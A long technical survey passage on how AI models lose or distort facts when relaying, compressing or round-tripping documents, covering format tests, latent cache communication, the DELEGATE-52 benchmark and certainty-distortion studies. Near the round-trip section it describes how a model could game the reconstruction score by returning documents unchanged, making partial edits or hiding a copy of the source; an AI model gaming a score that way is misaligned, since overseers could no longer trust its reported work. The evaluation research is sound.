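| JSON with fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.7 points |
| Subject-predicate-object lines | 83.0% | 64.5% | 20.7 points |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 14.2 points |

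In fact recall, JSON rose from fourth place after the first hop to second after the sixth. Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but three times as much over the next five, so it is unlikely that JSON rose simply because the weak model had lost the difficult facts early and only easy ones remained.

JSON's advantage probably came from its fixed fields, which gave each fact a stable place. The model could choose its own keys in the key-value format, so a key could change at every hop. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed fields, so the advantage could also come from JSON's nesting or from how common JSON is in training data.

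For chains of up to six hops, the instructed prose still had the highest average recall, even with the weak model. If each format kept losing facts at its own rate, JSON would overtake the prose at about the ninth or tenth hop, but no chain in the experiment was that long. Zeng suggests that a strong model convert the source into JSON and weak models then pass it on, which should avoid most of the initial loss, but nobody has tested that combination in this set-up.

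### Structure preserves errors too

A format that resists change should also preserve mistakes. To test this, Zeng let the weak model run for three hops and then had a program replace one person's name in the message with a name that appeared nowhere in the brief. In one case, "Felix Okafor" became "Hassan Petrov". Each chain then continued for three more hops in two copies, one with the correct name and one with the wrong one. The replacement was possible in 164 of 200 chains; in the others, the correct name had already disappeared.

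The wrong name survived all three further hops in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format. In the untouched copies, the correct name survived in 86 to 100 percent, so the model copied the wrong name about as reliably as the correct one. Key-value lines had the lowest survival rate for the wrong name, but only because that format tended to lose names of any kind.

The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage, but the samples were small, and the free-prose results are consistent with a loss of up to 13 points. The injected error was also mild, because no other fact in the brief depended on the name. Zeng didn't test errors that might contradict other facts, such as a wrong total or start date. A contradiction could help a model notice the error, or it could lead the model to change the correct facts to fit.

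Wang and colleagues found that a structured message can pass on false permissions as effectively as true ones. They gave a receiving agent a message in which each fact had a field listing who was allowed to see it, and counted how often the agent's output disclosed a fact to the wrong audience. With correct lists, taken from the researchers' own annotations, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B disclosed nothing improperly in 48 tests each. With the permissions reversed, they disclosed facts improperly in 44 and 38 tests, respectively. When 30 percent of the permission labels were wrong, they did so in 11 and 15. The fields protected the facts only because their contents were right, and a working system would need a model to fill them in.

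Zeng's study is a single-author preprint, and its evidence on weak relays comes from one very small model. The two models differ in family, size, compression and the software that runs them, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap. The study also ran each combination of brief and format only once. A partial repeat with a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, was scored only on string recall and showed the same pattern of small early losses and slow drift in free prose. The result for strong models is therefore better supported than the ranking of formats for weak ones, but both come from short English briefs with exactly twelve facts.

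### Passing internal states instead of text

Some systems let one model pass its internal numbers to another instead of text. As a model reads, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. It also stores keys and values in a KV cache, which it uses to look back at earlier tokens. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that hidden states include the effects of context and intermediate reasoning but lack the keys in the cache. Passing either hidden states or the cache works most easily between models with the same or a similar architecture, and leaves no message that a person can read.

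In principle, hidden states lose nothing about the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under certain conditions, transformer language models give different texts different hidden states. They found no two texts with the same states in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that a guarantee that only one text matches the states doesn't make that text easy to compute. The guarantee also doesn't show that a receiving model can use what the states contain.

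Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the cache carries stated facts to the receiving model. They gave the sending model four invented pairs, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked the receiver which of four names went with a given word. The receiver didn't see the pairs, so it could answer reliably only if the cache carried them. As a control, the researchers sometimes gave it the cache from a different example. They ran each test on 500 examples three times, using three published systems.

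| System and receiving model | What the receiver gets | Correct with the right cache | Correct with another example's cache | Correct with the pairs as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | The sender's whole cache | 100% | 11–12% | 100% |
| LatentMAS, Mistral-Nemo-12B | The sender's whole cache | 84–86% | 23–25% | 99.8–100% |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 11 of 36 layers of the cache | 31–33% | 22–23% | 99.8% |
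| C2C, Qwen3-8B | The cache of a different model, converted by a trained network | 23% | 21–25% | 99.6–100% |

With the wrong cache, Qwen3-8B scored well below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it used the pairs in that cache. About 64 percent of its answers matched the other example's label. The full cache worked as well as text for Qwen3-8B but worse than text for Mistral-Nemo-12B. KVComm transferred only a little information about the pairs, and the test detected no transfer of them through C2C. Cheng and colleagues tested one configuration of each system, so a different choice of layers or a retrained converter might do better.

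A higher benchmark score is poor evidence that a cache has carried any facts. On medical exam questions that the receiver could often answer alone, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, while substituting another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The model benefited from having a well-formed cache, almost regardless of its content. Zhang and Emu found a similar pattern on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026). Latent messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem.

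A tester can also change one fact at a time. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), one copy of Qwen3-4B sent a cache to another, and changing a single private fact in that cache moved the probability of the target answer by 13.8 percentage points. The paper's detector identified 93.1 percent of such substitutions and raised false alarms on about 5 percent of unaltered messages. The facts were synthetic and known in advance, so this is still far from a method for reading arbitrary caches.

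### Compressing text into a few vectors

A full cache is large. Other methods compress a text into one or a few vectors, but the result then depends much more on how the vectors were trained. *Memory Tokens* (2025), for instance, describes training a single vector for one text until an unchanged language model reproduces that text word for word. One vector can therefore hold an exact text, but each new text needs its own training run.

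General-purpose compression is less exact. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) examined xRAG, a method that turns a passage into vectors for a language model to read. The vectors mostly kept the general topic and lost specific details. When the model tried to reconstruct the passage, it invented much of the content. Place names survived better than other named entities.

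Embeddings for search, which represent a whole text as one vector, also contain more detail than their purpose requires. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained models to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from embeddings produced by three systems. The models exactly recovered between 11 and 25 percent of general instructions and between 15 and 47 percent of instructions about health, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. A better reconstruction method might recover more.

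The reconstructions also show why similarity scores can't replace measuring fact recall. On BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100, including those where most reconstructions were not exact. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how many names or numbers were right. A reconstruction with the wrong dose or drug could still score highly, because most of its words would match.

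### Text as images, and images as text

Models that accept images can also read text from an image of a page, which may take fewer tokens than the text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) proposes storing older parts of a conversation as page images and shrinking them as they age, so that old text gradually blurs. According to *Pixels for Programs?* (2026), the DeepSeek-OCR model read back about 97 percent of the text correctly when the page image used more than a tenth as many tokens as the text. At a twentieth, accuracy fell to about 60 percent. The pages were English documents of 600 to 1,300 tokens, and the model was specially trained to read page images, so these figures may not hold for program code or other models.

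A picture of a page still contains the words, but more is lost when a model draws what a text describes and the same or another model then describes the drawing. Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, ran such loops with seven systems and found large differences between them. BAGEL kept the meaning fairly stable over many steps, while VILA-U lost it quickly despite good scores on single steps. Typical errors affected details that a fact list would contain: four clocks became a crowd of clocks, a brown bus turned yellow, and a clock lost its position in the scene.

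*Saying the Unsaid* (2025) reports that systems tend to replace parts of a picture or text with concepts they associate more strongly with the rest of it, as when a caption turned a cow into a pig. Over long loops, the original content can disappear. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 loops of 100 steps from 100 varied prompts. The results fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses in storms, cathedral interiors and palatial rooms. One loop began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

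In a separate comparison of four image generators and four captioning models, Hintze and colleagues found that the choice of captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed per step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2 percent. The models were all fairly small, older open models, and no step included instructions to preserve particular facts, so the loops are weak evidence about a system that uses one image to convey a known list of details.

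Closed questions also work for images. In UniCycle, a benchmark in *UniCorn* (2026), a model draws a picture from an instruction and then answers questions about the instruction by looking at its own picture. The benchmark has 1,401 test cases and scores each answer separately, so it can show, for example, whether the model lost the number of clocks in the instruction or only their colour. Because the same model draws and reads the picture, a wrong answer may come from either step.

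## Testing by turning the content back into the original

In a round-trip test, a model transforms the source, a fresh session reverses the transformation, and the tester compares the result with the original. The source serves as the ground truth, so the tester doesn't need to write the list of facts and matching questions that a fact recall test requires. Writing these takes a long time for a document of several pages, and a fact recall test can't detect the loss of anything missing from the list.

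The second session must be fresh because a model that still had the source in its context could copy it. A fresh session has only the transformed text and an instruction, like any receiver in a relay.

The method comes from machine translation, where researchers use back-translation, translating a text into another language and back, to judge a translation system without a reference translation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies the idea to long series of document edits.

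One example uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The tester asks the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then asks it in a new session to merge the files into one ledger in chronological order. If the model drops an entry while splitting or changes an amount while merging, the final ledger will differ from the original, so the tester can detect the error without having a correct set of category files.

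Let s₀ be the source, σᵢ the i-th transformation as the model actually performs it, mistakes included, and σᵢ⁻¹ the model's attempt to reverse it. The document after round trip i is then

sᵢ = σᵢ⁻¹(σᵢ(sᵢ₋₁))

Each trip starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can accumulate. A trip consists of two edits, which are two hops of a chain. The reconstruction score after k edits, written RS@k, compares the latest version with the source:

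RS@k = sim(s₀, sₙ), where n = k/2

Here sim is a similarity function that gives 1 when two documents have the same content and lower values as they diverge. The scores below are multiplied by 100, so RS@20 = 80 means a similarity of 0.8 after ten round trips.

### A benchmark with 52 kinds of document

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research used this method to build a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, ledgers, recipes, subtitles, music notation and textile patterns. Each of its 310 test environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten pairs of forward and backward instructions. For the ledger, other pairs convert the amounts to euros or rewrite the file in the format of Beancount, an accounting program. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are documents on a related topic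 that aren't needed for the edit.

The team ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, in each environment. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs were repeated in a new order.

For each kind of document, the team wrote a parser, a program that extracts the content in a fixed structure, and a function that compares two parsed documents. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, and the similarity is

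sim = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Reordering the ingredients or writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged, but changing 200 g to 800 g can lower it a lot. To check each parser, the team removed K of a document's N blocks and required the score to fall to 1 − K/N or lower.

### Scores after 20 edits

Every model lost content over the series. The table shows the three best models and three others. A large failure is a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

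| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The average final score across all 19 models was about 50. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so the score after one trip can be a poor predictor of the score after many.

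Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models finishing with at least 98 points, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. In separate tests of single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured documents lost somewhat less than ordinary prose. Average scores ranged from 97.3 for science and engineering files to 89.9 for everyday documents such as recipes.

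According to the paper's summary, the best three models corrupt an average of 25 percent of document content. This loosely describes a loss of 25 points on a score that measures weighted similarity, not the number of wrong words or entries. For example, a recipe would lose 20 points if its ingredients scored 0.5 and its steps and tips were intact. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that these models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", which describes a frequency rather than a loss of points. In the table, between 38 and 55 percent of these models' runs included a large failure.

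GPT 5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was released in March 2026 and scored 71.5. The tested version of GPT 4o, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7. If models keep improving at that rate, the exact scores will soon be out of date.

### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Although the averages fall smoothly, a typical run on a single document has several round trips with almost no loss and then one in which the score drops by 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the total loss to these large drops. Their figures for individual models are somewhat higher, from 81 to 97 percent.

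Smaller errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, about 3 to 8 points over a whole run. The gap between strong and weak models therefore comes almost entirely from large failures, which happen later and less often in strong models. As a result, a tester who spot-checks two or three round trips of a strong model will probably see nearly perfect results, even if the next one would have lost a third of the ledger.

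The team also separated deletion from corruption, which roughly correspond to omission on the one hand and alteration or addition on the other. They counted elements such as ledger entries in the original and the reconstruction, and defined

coverage = min(elements in reconstruction / elements in original, 1)

The loss from deletion is then 1 − coverage, and the loss from corruption is coverage − sim. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and a similarity of 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2. On the 38 kinds of document where such counts made sense, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, and 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude 4.6 models.

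The count can miss deletions. If the model had dropped ten entries and invented ten others, coverage would be 1 and the whole loss would count as corruption. In a second analysis, the team labelled individual failures by type, and the contrast was much weaker. Deletions made up 28 percent of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43 percent for GPT 4o. Both results can be right if weak models' deletions were less frequent but larger, as when an output stops halfway through a file.

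Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, recommended word-count checks to IT Brew for documents that aren't supposed to change. Such a check would catch an output that stops halfway, but it would miss a wrong amount in a ledger, and the stronger models mostly make errors of that second kind.

### Length, distractors and variety

In further experiments, the team changed one condition at a time. The table gives the results for GPT 5.4. The comparison scores differ because some experiments used only part of the benchmark.

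| Change | Final score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 77.8 | 71.5 with distractors |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 59.9 | 91.4 with about 1,000 tokens |
| The same edit and its inverse in every trip | 87.1 | 66.9 with varied edits |
| 100 edits instead of 20 | 58.7 | 72.9 after 20 edits |
| Tools for handling files and running code | 68.3 | 71.5 without tools |

Laban and colleagues measured the effect of document size using five documents, each cut to six lengths. Every additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. A constant loss of 0.7 points per trip would have totaled 7 points after ten, so the extra loss from length grew more slowly than the number of trips. Laban and colleagues describe this as a snowballing effect, but the figures don't show that each error made the next one more likely.

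Distractors had little effect after one trip. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher, and GPT 4.1 scored slightly lower. After ten trips, all four models in this experiment scored 3 to 8 points higher without them. This is an argument against forwarding extra background in a relay in case the receiver needs it.

Repeating a single edit caused much less damage than alternating between several. The difference was 18 to 23 points for the four models compared, and it appeared only after the first round trip. A tester who translates a document into French and back ten times will therefore get a more favourable result than one who also splits, sorts and reformats it.

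Over 100 edits, losses slowed but did not stop. GPT 5.4 lost about 20 points in the first 10 edits, 13.5 more by the 50th and another 7.5 by the 100th. The team had no new tasks for this experiment, so the later round trips repeated edits the model had already done many times.

### Whether tools would prevent the loss

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full. An agent with tools could instead edit only the necessary lines or write a short program to make the changes. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average.

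In the Hacker News thread on *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user simonw objected that reading and rewriting a whole file sends it through the model again. The paper's set-up had no commands for replacing or inserting a single passage, and simonw considers such commands essential. simonw argues that the results reflect the design of the tools more than the models.

The objection is partly right. GPT 4.1 ran code in only 10 percent of its edits and mostly rewrote files itself. But GPT 5.4 ran code in about half of its edits, so it could make targeted replacements, and it still finished at 68.3. The agents also had an advantage with distractors, because they saw only the file names and could choose which files to open. Better tools would probably reduce the loss, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much. They would also help less with edits that change every line,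 such as converting a ledger to another format, unless the agent could write a program to do the conversion. In many relays, the model has to write a new text anyway.

Microsoft addressed the same point in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention. It described the tool experiment as a simplified set-up that doesn't represent production systems, which can add verification steps and specialised tools. It called DELEGATE-52 a stress test and diagnostic tool, and said the benchmark measures whether content survives, not overall model ability, task success or users' results.

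Newer benchmarks suggest that agents with access to real office files still have trouble preserving them. *DocOps* (2026) tested combinations of models and tools by checking the edited files directly. Scores fell substantially when a task required an agent to keep track of earlier steps or preserve a document's structure. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest did worse on tasks that combined several edits than on single edits. Both benchmarks differ from DELEGATE-52 in their tasks and scoring, so they don't show how far newer agents have improved on its results.

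### Why general similarity scores are a poor substitute

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, and a general similarity score would save most of it. Laban and colleagues tested several such scores on 9,851 reconstructions from the main experiment, using the parser scores as the standard. They used Spearman's ρ to measure how well each score agreed with the parser scores. It compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

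The best alternative was to have GPT 5.4 compare the two documents and rate their equivalence from 0 to 100, which gave a ρ of 0.63. Many reconstructions were easy to score because they were far too short, so the team repeated the comparison on about 4,600 whose length was within 20 percent of the original. GPT 5.4's ρ fell to 0.47. Methods that compare characters or word sequences reached about 0.40. BERTScore reached 0.28, probably in part because it reads only the first 512 tokens.

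Like string recall, methods that compare surface text tended to be too strict about harmless changes, such as reordered ingredients. Embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents with serious errors.

These correlations may understate how good the judge is. Each kind of document has its own parser and weights, so a score of 70 for a recipe and 70 for a chess game need not mean equal damage, and even a good judge would disagree with the parsers about such comparisons. The parsers can also be wrong. The team inspected round trips with very low scores to find parsers that deducted points for harmless changes, but this inspection would have missed errors that a parser failed to detect, because the scores would have stayed high.

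Laban and colleagues also reject the judge as too expensive, estimating that it would roughly double the cost of the experiment, but accuracy is the better reason to prefer parsers. Their own figures don't support the cost estimate. At $4 to $5 per 1,000 judgments, the 58,900 judgments for ten round trips in 310 environments with 19 models would cost less than $300.

### Errors that a round trip can't show

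A low score doesn't show which of the two steps failed. If an entry is missing from the reconstructed ledger, the model may have left it out of the category files or lost it during the merge. The difference matters in a relay because the receiver usually works with the transformed version and nobody converts it back. A model that splits ledgers perfectly but merges them badly would score poorly but still be safe to use for splitting.

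*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for editing office files, outlines a way to separate splitting errors from merging errors but does not test it. For the ledger, the tester would compare the model's category files with a correct set to find splitting errors, have the model merge the correct set to find merging errors, and have it merge its own files to see the combined effect. However, someone would have to prepare the correct category files, work that a round trip was meant to avoid.

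A high score can also be misleading, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model converts a $100 expense to euros at a rate of 0.80 instead of the correct 0.90. The euro ledger then shows €80 instead of €90. If the next session also uses 0.80, it divides 80 by 0.80 and restores the $100 exactly. The round trip gets a perfect score even though the figure in the euro ledger is wrong.

Laban and colleagues think errors in the two steps are unlikely to cancel out because models make errors at random. That is reasonable for a dropped entry but less so for a misunderstanding, since the same model may misunderstand both instructions in the same way. Using a different model for the second step would make this less likely. If the conversion follows a fixed rule, a program could do the second step, which would remove the problem.

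Their own figures show that damage sometimes reverses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual drops totaled 22.2 points per run on average, but its final score was only 19.1 points below 100, so its score must have risen by about 3 points in total on other trips. One possible cause is a later edit that sorts the ledger and puts misplaced entries back in order.

A model could also produce a perfect reconstruction by returning the document unchanged at both steps. To find out how often this happened, the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits by whether the model had attempted the instruction. In 93.8 percent of cases, the model had at least partly carried out the instruction. Unchanged, empty and unrelated outputs together made up 3.0 percent.

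Partial attempts are a bigger concern because a smaller change is usually easier to reverse. The model carried out only some of the instruction in 16.7 percent of the edits, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high. The judge checked only whether the model had attempted the edit, so it would not have caught the wrong exchange rate.

Another shortcut is to keep a hidden copy of the source, for example in a comment at the end of the transformed file, so that the next session could restore the original without reversing anything. DELEGATE-52 makes this less likely by excluding tasks that only add content and by not telling the model that another session will undo the edit. Laban and colleagues warn that the risk would grow if developers trained models on the reconstruction score, because training could reward doing nothing or saving copies.

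The source may also be in the model's training data. A model that has memorised a famous speech could easily reconstruct it from a bad translation. The team therefore avoided very well-known documents, although all the documents it used came from the public web.

### Summaries have no exact inverse

A round trip only works if the transformed version contains everything needed to rebuild the original. In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, nine image models edited six photographs and then tried to reverse the edits. After ten round trips, none scored much above 30. But some tasks involved repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then restoring the original. The painted version doesn't contain the photograph's fine detail, so even an ideal model would have to invent it. The low scores therefore combine the models' errors with losses that the tasks made unavoidable.

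Summaries have the same problem because many sources can share the same good summary. If a summary of the pump report keeps only the suspected seal and the ban on restarting, a reader can't tell from it whether there were 2 failures in 14 tests or 3 in 20. In information theory, this means that H(X | M), the uncertainty about the source that remains after reading the message, is greater than zero. DELEGATE-52 excludes edits that lose information in this way.

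A separate file can make some edits reversible even though they lose information. For example, when a task reorders a document's sections, DELEGATE-52 has the model save the original order in a small table. The same approach would work for a summary if the model saved everything it left out, but the reconstruction score would then measure that file and be almost useless for judging the summary.

A tester can have a model expand a summary into a full document and compare the result with the source, but the score is hard to interpret. The model will fill gaps with plausible details, and some will be right by chance. The reconstruction will also lose points for missing details that the summary was supposed to leave out. The tester can reduce the effect of lucky guesses by also having the model reconstruct the document from its title alone, then crediting the summary only for any improvement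 over that score.

To address the second problem, the tester has to decide which details the summary should have kept. Once those details are listed, a fact recall test is simpler than a reconstruction. Round trips are most useful for translation, reformatting and other re-encodings that are supposed to keep everything.

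## Testing whether implications, certainty and scope survive

Implication preservation means that someone who reads only the summary would draw the same conclusions as someone who reads the source, with none lost and none added. A tester can check this even though no model can rebuild a source exactly from a summary. In the pump message, a possible cause became a certain one and a ban on restarting disappeared. Fact recall missed both errors, but a test of implication preservation can catch them.

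### Checking entailment in both directions

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. "Both pumps failed" entails "Pump B failed" if pump B is one of the two. Language researchers often use a looser standard, under which a text entails a statement if an ordinary reader would conclude that the statement is almost certainly true. It suits relays because people leave a lot unstated. In strict logic, "The seal may be the cause" could be true even if the writer knew that the seal was the cause. But an ordinary reader would conclude that the cause is still unsettled, because a writer who knew would normally have said so.

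A tester has to check entailment in both directions. To find additions, the tester checks whether the source entails each statement in the message. To find omissions, the tester checks whether the message entails each statement in the source. An alteration fails both checks, because the new value doesn't follow from the source and the old value doesn't follow from the message.

| Change | Source | Message | Does the source entail the message? | Does the message entail the source? |
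|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | Pump B failed twice | There were two failures of pump B | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | Pump B failed and pump C leaked | Pump B failed | Yes | No |
| Addition | Pump B failed | Pump B failed and pump C leaked | No | Yes |
| Alteration | Pump B failed | Pump C failed | No | No |
| Wider scope | Pump B leaks below 5 °C | Pump B leaks at every temperature | No | Yes |
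| Narrower scope | Pump B leaks at every temperature | Pump B leaks below 5 °C | Yes | No |

Whether a check catches a change in certainty can depend on the standard. Changing "may be the cause" to "is the cause" fails the check from source to message under either standard. The reverse change is easier to miss. In strict logic, if a seal is the cause, then it also may be the cause, so the weakened message passes that check. Only the check from message to source detects the lost certainty.

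In a good paraphrase, every statement follows from the source, and every statement in the source follows from the paraphrase. In a summary, every statement should still follow from the source, but only the part of the source that the receiver needs has to follow from the summary. A tester who checks only whether the message follows from the source would give full marks to the message "Pump B failed", and even to an empty message. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the important question about an AI summary is whether the reader can still recover the missing context. They want AI tools for scientific literature to report how much a summary leaves out and how recoverable it is. A receiver that can't open the source can recover only what the message entails.

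### An implication test for the pump report

An implication test turns the two checks into a procedure:

1. Before any model writes a message, list conclusions that follow from the source. Add some that don't follow but that a careless reader might draw.
2. Have a second person label each conclusion as following from the source, contradicted by it or left open. Remove those on which the two people disagree.
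3. Give the grader the source and the list. If it gets labels wrong even with the source, it will also make mistakes that look like losses in the relay.
4. Give a fresh session of the grader only the message, ask for the same labels and compare them with the list.

According to the source in the pump example, the pump failed twice in 14 tests below 5 °C, the seal is a possible cause, and no one may restart the pump until Ortiz approves. The message reads, "Pump B fails in the cold because of a bad seal. Ortiz will approve the restart."

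| Conclusion | From the source | From the message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 14 cold tests passed | Follows | Open |
| The cause is unsettled | Follows | Contradicted |
| Restarting without approval breaks the instruction | Follows | Open |
| The seal is the cause | Open | Follows |
| Ortiz will approve the restart | Open | Follows |
| Pump B failed in most of the cold tests | Contradicted | Graders may disagree |

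The message supports none of the three conclusions that follow from the source, and it supports two that don't. The last row is hard to grade because "fails in the cold" doesn't say how often. One reader will take it to mean nearly every time and another to mean now and then.

The tester should report two rates: the share of correct conclusions that the message lost and the share of unsupported conclusions that it added. A single score would count not giving a cause the same as giving the wrong one. The difference matters because a receiver can ask about a gap but will probably act on a false statement.

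The list should draw on every part of the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that model summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The difference could still matter because exceptions and limitations often come late in a document.

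Researchers routinely check a summary's statements against its source, and mutual entailment is a common definition of paraphrase. This procedure builds on those methods by adding a list of tempting false conclusions, measuring two separate rates and using both for relays, but it has not itself been validated. Anyone who uses the test should first compare the grader's labels with those of several people on a sample of messages.

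### How automatic checkers work

Researchers had automated the comparison of a summary with its source in three main ways before 2025.

An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early models learned mostly from pairs of single sentences, so checkers for longer texts compared each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source and kept the best match. This works badly when a conclusion depends on two source sentences. For example, "The pump that failed in the cold needs approval to restart" follows only from the first and last sentences of the pump report together.

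Question-based checkers write questions from one text, answer them from both texts and compare the answers. They can reveal additions when the questions come from the message, and omissions when they come from the source. But short answers hide changes in certainty, as they do in tests of fact recall.

Claim-based checkers split the message into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and check every claim against the source. "Pump B fails in the cold because of a bad seal" becomes "Pump B fails in the cold", "Pump B has a bad seal" and "The bad seal causes the failures". The tester can then see which part of the sentence lacks support. But splitting can change the meaning. If a program divides "Do not restart the pump until Ortiz approves" into "Do not restart the pump" and "Ortiz approves", the claims omit the condition and add an approval that wasn't in the message.

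A large language model can now do all of this from written instructions, and it can read both documents whole. It can also grade the strength of a claim. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a method that searches a scientific paper for the evidence behind a claim, then scores how far the claim's wording exceeds that evidence. Such a score could distinguish "may cause" from "causes", which a check for the right topic and names would treat as equal.

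Model judges have biases, such as favoring a summary for its position. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) measured how often judges choosing between human and generated summaries picked the first or last one regardless of which summary was there. The experiment used one human summary of about 100 words per document, so its exact rates may not carry over to other texts. Testers can still guard against this bias with little effort by running each comparison in both orders and distrusting any verdict that changes.

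### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used a judge with this precaution to measure certainty. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between an original text x₀ and a model's version x₁ is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. Older classifiers, which rate one text at a time, were less suitable for measuring this because they tended to give every text a high score and did not reliably detect the researchers' deliberate changes. The team therefore had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the original. The model chose from five labels, ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the team counted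 the pair as unchanged.

To validate the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's α was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while an individual person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore approximates the average reader at least as well as one more person would, which is good enough for comparing models across hundreds of texts but not for deciding whether one particular message has become too confident.

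Five models then rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They paraphrased both sets, retold the scientific findings as news and simplified the radiology findings for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty differed from the original's.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
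|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

These figures include slight changes and changes in both directions, so 75 percent doesn't mean that three-quarters of the news versions were misleading. The same judge found a difference in 23.9 percent of news texts that people had written about the same findings. The comparison is rough because those writers had other information and aims, but the gap is large. Claude and Gemini often adopted the phrasing of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", and dropped the original hedge.

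Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3. On the scientific texts, each raised certainty about as often as it lowered it. On the radiology texts, gpt-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

The changes also depended on how certain the original was. In Belem and colleagues' data, four of the five models made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences more certain, and 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones less certain. This partly agrees with Ghafouri and Ferrara, who found that texts along a chain moved towards moderate confidence from both sides, but here the models strengthened uncertain sentences more often than they weakened certain ones.

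When the paraphrase was repeated, nearly all the change in the science sentences came with the first rewrite. In radiology, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. Half the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests", so these chains started with more hedges that a rewrite could remove.

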